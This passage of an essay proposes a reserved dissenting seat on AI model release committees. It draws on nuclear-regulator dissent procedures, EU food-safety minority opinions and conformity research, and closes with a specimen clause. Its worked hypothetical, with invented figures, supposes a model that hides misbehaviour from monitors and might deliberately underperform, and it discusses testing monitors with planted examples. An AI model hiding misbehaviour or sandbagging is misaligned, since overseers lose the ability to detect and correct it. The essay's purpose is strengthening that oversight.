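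The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, gives dissenters a weaker form of this choice. An employee who formally disputes one of its decisions can list possible reviewers, and one of the three people who examine her case normally comes from that list. *NRC's Decision Making*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, describes a dispute in which this gave the dissenter little help. The NRC had let the Palo Verde plant operate for weeks with one emergency generator unavailable. One of the dissenter's candidates joined the review panel, but managers chose the other three members, and a majority sided with the managers. That majority may have been right, and the objection still led the panel to make 18 observations about how the agency had handled the approvals.

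A dissenter also needs protection from dismissal. The charter of Meta's Oversight Board allows members to be removed for breaking its code of conduct, but not for their decisions. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), whose scientific panels advise the EU on risks in food, has a looser rule. Its *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2020) permits the dismissal of a panel member for "not contributing effectively to the work", a phrase that an impatient majority might apply to someone who keeps objecting. The dissenter has some protection because EFSA's management board, not the panel, makes the decision. The drawback of Meta's stricter rule is that a committee may have to keep a poor member until her term ends.

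One argument for giving a dissenter a single, fairly short term is that a member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Members of the European Food Safety Authority's panels and Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can be reappointed twice. In 2004 the political scientists Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon found that trial judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their re-election approached. A single three-year term would remove the pressure to win reappointment. It would also replace a critic before her colleagues had spent too many years discounting her views, although nobody has tested whether they would listen more to her successor. But the company would lose experience. If a new member needs a year to learn how the company tests its models, a third of her term is over before she is fully useful.

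### One dissenter or two?

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of people to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one member of each group worked for him, and in most rounds they gave the same wrong answer aloud. The remaining member agreed with them in about 37% of those rounds, although people who did the task alone almost never made a mistake. When one of Asch's accomplices gave the correct answer, the errors fell to about a quarter of that rate.

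In another version, participants still made errors only 9% of the time, even though the ally's answer was worse than the majority's. Errors returned when an ally switched to the majority halfway through, but they rose less when he left the room with an excuse.

On a five-member committee, one dissenter can be an ally to a colleague with private doubts but may have no ally herself. A second reserved seat would give her one, though the evidence on whether she needs one is mixed. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, no lone dissenter won over the other three members, while in the later pilot experiment, lone dissenters who were right usually prevailed against two. Two reserved seats out of five would also leave the dissenters one vote short of a majority, which is a large change in who controls releases.

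Participants in Asch's conformity experiments could see the right answer and needed only the courage to say it. Most committee members who approve a model believe it is safe, so they have no doubts that an ally could help them voice. A company could therefore start with one dissenting seat and compare members' private verdicts with their public votes. If the other members keep writing down doubts that they don't voice, a second dissenting seat is probably worth having.

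### Evidence of her own

The dissenter should receive the raw test results as well as the briefing, and have at least one engineer who works for her. Suppose GPT-6 Astra hid misbehaviour in 1 of every 200 tasks, and a careful reader of the task records would recognise it. She would have about a 10% chance of seeing a case if she read 20 randomly chosen records, but her engineer would have a 78% chance after reading 300.

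The Bank of England gave its outside rate-setters their own economists for similar reasons. Under the 2020 rules, EFSA pays its experts €450 a day, including one day of preparation for each day of meetings. One day of preparation might suit a panel member who already knows the research, but it would not be enough to check the safety report on a new model.

Besides paying the engineer's salary, the company takes on a greater risk of leaks. It can reduce that risk by keeping the records on its own computers. It should also write down in advance what employees may tell the dissenter, because the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 disagreed with the company about that kind of rule.

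### A vote, a veto or a delay

A veto gives one person too much power. In the old Polish parliament, any deputy could end a session and cancel its laws, and foreign governments bribed deputies to do so. During Augustus III's thirty-year reign, only one session passed any legislation. A dissenter on a safety committee is unlikely to take bribes, but a veto would let her block a decision even when she was mistaken.

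A better rule gives the dissenter an ordinary vote and the right to delay each model once, for a fixed number of days, while the company runs a test she names. With the earlier invented figures, even a right to delay is worth granting only if a miss is several times as bad as a false alarm. In Che and Kartik's theory, someone with the power to decide also searches less hard for evidence. Requiring the dissenter to name a test should reduce that problem, because she gains nothing from the delay unless the test finds something.

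The NRC's procedures for staff dissent offer a guide to how long a delay should last. Staff can object to a draft before the agency adopts it, called non-concurrence, or file a "differing professional opinion" against a position it has already adopted. The 2023 rules set a target of 135 business days, or about six months, for resolving a differing opinion, and another 77 for an appeal. A six-month review would be too slow to help a dissenter at OpenAI, which confirmed that it would not release the successor to GPT-6 Astra 25 days after Astra's release.

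In March 2026 the NRC cut its targets to 11–21 business days for differing opinions and 11–15 for objections to drafts, which had typically taken 59. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that two trials of the new process for drafts averaged 7.5 days. The agency now ranks objections by importance to safety and frees the reviewers from other work. Mike King, its executive director for operations, said the reviews would be as thorough as before. Two quick trials can't confirm that, but they suggest ten business days is a realistic limit for many objections. It would be too short if the test required new equipment or software.

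### How nuclear regulators handle written dissent

The NRC's rules for differing opinions (2023) require the dissenter to describe the position she disputes, the likely consequences if the agency ignores her and the alternatives she proposes. The review panel then writes a summary of the issues and asks her to agree to it. On an AI committee, this step would stop the majority from answering the wrong objection. For example, if the fifth member says the monitors may be detecting less, pointing out that Astra draws fewer flags doesn't answer the objection, because monitors that detect less would also raise fewer flags.

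The panel must ignore the dissenter's motives and qualifications. Its chair usually comes from another office and cannot be the dissenter's boss or her boss's boss. The panel can interview people, examine records and consult outside experts, but its report does not bind the manager who makes the decision. The manager must explain the decision in writing. If the dissenter disagrees with the decision, she can appeal to the head of the agency's staff or, in some cases, to the commissioners, but she still has to carry it out in the meantime.

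Employees rarely use the procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing opinions in about ten years. It surveyed the 12 dissenters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard them, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey excluded people who had left, perhaps because of how the agency treated them. A dissenter's satisfaction also does not prove that the agency reached a better decision.

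Dissent doesn't always favour more caution. UCS's *Obstruction of Injustice* describes how an NRC employee challenged five violations that inspectors had recorded at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska. The employee argued that no regulation covered the matters cited, and the review panel agreed. A safety committee that published, or at least kept a record of, such objections could learn about its false alarms as well as the problems it missed.

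Formal protection has not removed fear of reprisal. In the 2014 assessment, 18% of NRC staff worried that filing a differing opinion could hurt their careers, and another 46% were unsure. An internal study, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found about five reports of reprisal in three years. It concluded that perceived reprisals may keep employees quiet but that the data did not conclusively show reprisals to be pervasive. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, drew a harsher conclusion from the same study. He noted that only 68% of employees in a 2015 survey said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and argued that the NRC would not tolerate such figures at a power plant. Both readings can be correct, since a few widely known cases may frighten hundreds of people.

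Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's system. People who had filed objections worried mainly about whether the process worked, and the managers who ruled on them about how long it took. Harrison recommended keeping the procedure open to everyone but letting managers quickly close repeated objections that contained no new information. He also found wide agreement inside the agency that it should keep the procedure even if no objection ever changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. An AI company may also value giving staff a formal answer, but that benefit is separate from better decisions.

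### Minority opinions on scientific panels

EU food law (*Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2002) requires EFSA's panels to record minority opinions. Under EFSA's own rules, a dissenter must present her opinion no later than the meeting that will vote on the draft, give her arguments and identify the passage she disputes. The panel must discuss her opinion, and EFSA publishes it under her name as part of the panel's opinion. Everything else that members say or write during the deliberations stays confidential.

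A minority opinion can prompt an agency to ask whether its experts need to do more work, as happened with Amflora, a genetically modified potato that the chemical company BASF had developed for making starch. The potato carried a gene for resistance to certain antibiotics, and critics feared that the gene might pass to bacteria. In 2009 EFSA reported that its panels considered harm from such genes unlikely, but two members filed minority opinions. EFSA asked the panels whether these opinions called for clarification or further research. The chairs replied that the panels had already considered them extensively and that no more work was necessary.

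The European Commission approved BASF's genetically modified potato in March 2010, and Hungary sued. The EU's General Court annulled the approval in 2013 because the Commission had not sent its amended draft decisions, EFSA's 2009 opinion and the minority opinions to the committees of national representatives that should have considered them. The court said the result could have been different if the Commission had sent them, according to *EU court annuls Commission approval of BASF's GM potato* (2013).

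The court ruled on the procedure, not on whether the two dissenters were right about the gene. Still, their opinions were on record, and a government and a court could use them years after the panels had outvoted the two. The ruling came too late to affect the market, because BASF had already given up on selling the potato in Europe. An AI committee's minority report would have to reach someone with the power to act on it much faster.

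Meta's Oversight Board publishes minority views without names. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company had set no end date. Some members, identified in the decision only as "a minority" of the board, also wanted Facebook to make suspended users acknowledge their wrongdoing before returning. Anonymity protects members from angry users and politicians, but it also prevents them from building a reputation for having been right.

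### The new scientific panels on AI

The EU's scientific panel on AI can alert the Commission's AI Office to systemic risks from general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel's members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and the European Commission says it recruited 60 experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), the panel adopts its own rules by simple majority, with the agreement of its secretariat. The rules must cover voting, including a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. The article does not require the rules to cover minority opinions, but the panel may add them.

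A silence procedure is fast, but it makes agreement hard to interpret. If 57 of 60 experts say nothing about a draft alert, some may have endorsed it and others may not have opened the email. EFSA gets a more useful record by requiring members at a meeting to vote for or against a draft.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed two ways for the UN's panel to handle disagreement. A committee of experts would write an annual report that included every credible scientific position. A council of 40 governments would then review it. Any government could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, so political objections would appear in the footnotes and scientific ones in the main text. This would keep one government from blocking the report, but somebody would still have to decide which scientific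 positions were credible.

The General Assembly chose a simpler design in August 2025. Its panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no council of governments above them to add footnotes. The resolution appears to let the experts decide how to record disagreement.

### What to publish

Publishing a dissent lets outsiders check later who was right and gives the majority a reason to answer it well. A written dissent also gives overseers something to request. In September 2026, two senior members of Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effects of the many changes it was making to its rules. In their letter, posted on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026), they demanded every non-concurrence and differing opinion that staff had filed about the changes, along with the managers' responses.

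People speak differently when they expect an audience. In 1993 members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that their staff had kept transcripts of its meetings, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members were less willing to voice disagreement in the discussion afterwards. In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. They thought the better preparation probably outweighed the conformity.

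Trade secrets make it harder for an AI company to publish dissents. A good objection to a monitor may explain how to evade it, so publishing it would help competitors, criminals and possibly future models trained on the text. At the NRC, the dissenter says whether she wants the file made public, and managers decide what they can release. If an AI company did the same, its executives could hide an embarrassing objection by calling it confidential.

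The best compromise is probably to keep the discussion private and send the full dissent to the company's board before release. The company would publish a summary a few months later. Outsiders would learn what the dispute was about and how the majority answered, but not how to defeat the monitor. To discourage unnecessary secrecy, someone outside management should approve what the summary omits. The drawback is that the public would hear about a sound objection only after the model had been in use for months.

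### Methods that need no reserved seat

A committee can get some of the benefits of dissent by having everyone write down a verdict before the meeting. If five members estimate a risk independently, averaging their answers reduces the random part of the error by more than half, but doesn't correct a mistake they all share. Writing answers privately also reduces conformity. Asch's participants made errors about 12% of the time when they wrote their answers privately after hearing the majority, compared with 37% when they answered aloud.

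The committee should share facts before it shares verdicts. In 2010 Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that followed. They were also worse at solving hidden profiles, which are problems a group can solve only by pooling facts its members hold separately. Having members give their verdicts privately takes a few minutes and would be worthwhile on any committee, with or without a dissenter. It is a better choice than a dissenting seat when members already have the evidence but are reluctant to use it.

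A secret final vote protects employees who would otherwise have to contradict their boss openly, so it suits OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group better than a committee of outside directors. But the chief executive learns only how many members objected, not what they noticed. A secret first vote followed by an open discussion would preserve more of that information.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, combines privacy with an exchange of reasons. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, a coordinator sends everyone a summary, and they revise their answers over several rounds. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments, Delphi was more accurate than averaging people's first answers in 12 studies and less accurate in 2, with 2 ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies and less accurate in 1, with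 2 ties. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so the advantage may be smaller for experts on a new technology.

The Delphi method works for questions with a numerical answer, such as how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. For those questions, it would probably do better than a single dissenter and take only a few days. It is a poor way to discover that a test was faulty, because experts who have all read the same misleading report will converge on the same wrong number.

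To find mistakes that its reviewers have missed, a company needs somebody to look at the evidence afresh. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after referral to the clinic. The second diagnosis was distinctly different for 21% of patients, confirmed the first for 12%, and refined it for the rest. These figures exaggerate how often a fresh look would overturn an ordinary decision, because the cases were difficult and the researchers assumed that the second diagnosis was right. An outside team costs far more than a private vote and needs time to learn how the company works. It makes sense for one or two unusually dangerous releases a year, but a permanent member of the review body is cheaper if the company decides about a new model every month.

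But someone has to order an outside review, and a confident majority has little reason to. A member in a seat reserved for dissenters could be useful if she had the right to demand one, even if she never found a fault herself.

### A specimen clause

The following example clause is for a five-member committee that approves releases by majority vote. No company has adopted it, and its numbers are debatable.

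1. An outside body nominates three people with experience of testing AI models. The company's board appoints one of them to the reserved seat within 30 days, or the outside body does so. The member serves one three-year term.
2. Only an independent arbitrator may remove the member, and only for a serious breach of confidentiality or repeated absence.
3. The member receives all test results that bear on a release, may question the staff who produced them and may hire two engineers at the company's expense. The company may not penalise employees for answering truthfully.
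4. Before discussing a release, every member gives the secretary a private verdict and the facts behind it. The secretary circulates the facts before the meeting and the verdicts after the vote.
5. The reserved member may delay each model once, for up to ten business days, by naming a test and stating which results would support or answer the objection. The test may not repeat one that the company has already run properly. Any further delay needs a majority.
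6. If the committee approves a model over a written objection, it answers in writing. The board receives both documents before release. The company publishes a summary within 90 days, and the arbitrator approves any cuts.

The seat does not require a particular opinion, so its holder can change her mind without losing the seat. The outside body could still nominate three people who agree with the company, so the clause guarantees independence but not dissent.

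For example, the fifth member, who objects to GPT-6 Astra, suspects that flags have halved because the monitors catch less. To check, her engineers propose planting known examples of misbehaviour in task records, some in the style of Astra's reasoning and some in that of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and counting how many the monitors catch. Because this tests the monitors and not the model, Astra can't spoil it by deliberately underperforming.

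Suppose the monitors flagged Sol 200 times and Astra 100 times over the same number of tasks. If they catch 80% of the examples in Sol's style but only 40% in Astra's, each model probably misbehaved about 250 times, and the apparent improvement disappears. The fifth member now has a result her colleagues can check. She still needs two of their votes to stop the release. If she wins only one, the release goes ahead, but the board will have read her objection first and could intervene.

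If the monitors catch 80% of both kinds, Sol misbehaved about 250 times and Astra about 125. In that case, her objection was mistaken and delayed the company by up to two weeks. Because she said beforehand which result would answer it, she can vote for release without seeming to give in. The test could also mislead everyone, since engineers may write cruder examples than a model that has learned to hide its reasoning would produce. She would then have dropped a sound objection because of a test she had agreed to accept.

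A member who objected to every model would delay each one by ten business days. At six models a year, that is 12 weeks of delay, and the company could not remove him until his term ended. The company could avoid much of the delay by giving him the evidence two weeks before the committee meets. He would also have to keep inventing new tests and predicting their results, and after a dozen harmless results his colleagues would have good reason to ignore his predictions. Limiting him to three delays a year would halve the total delay, but the same limit would apply to a careful dissenter, who might have none left when an unsafe model came up for approval late in the year.
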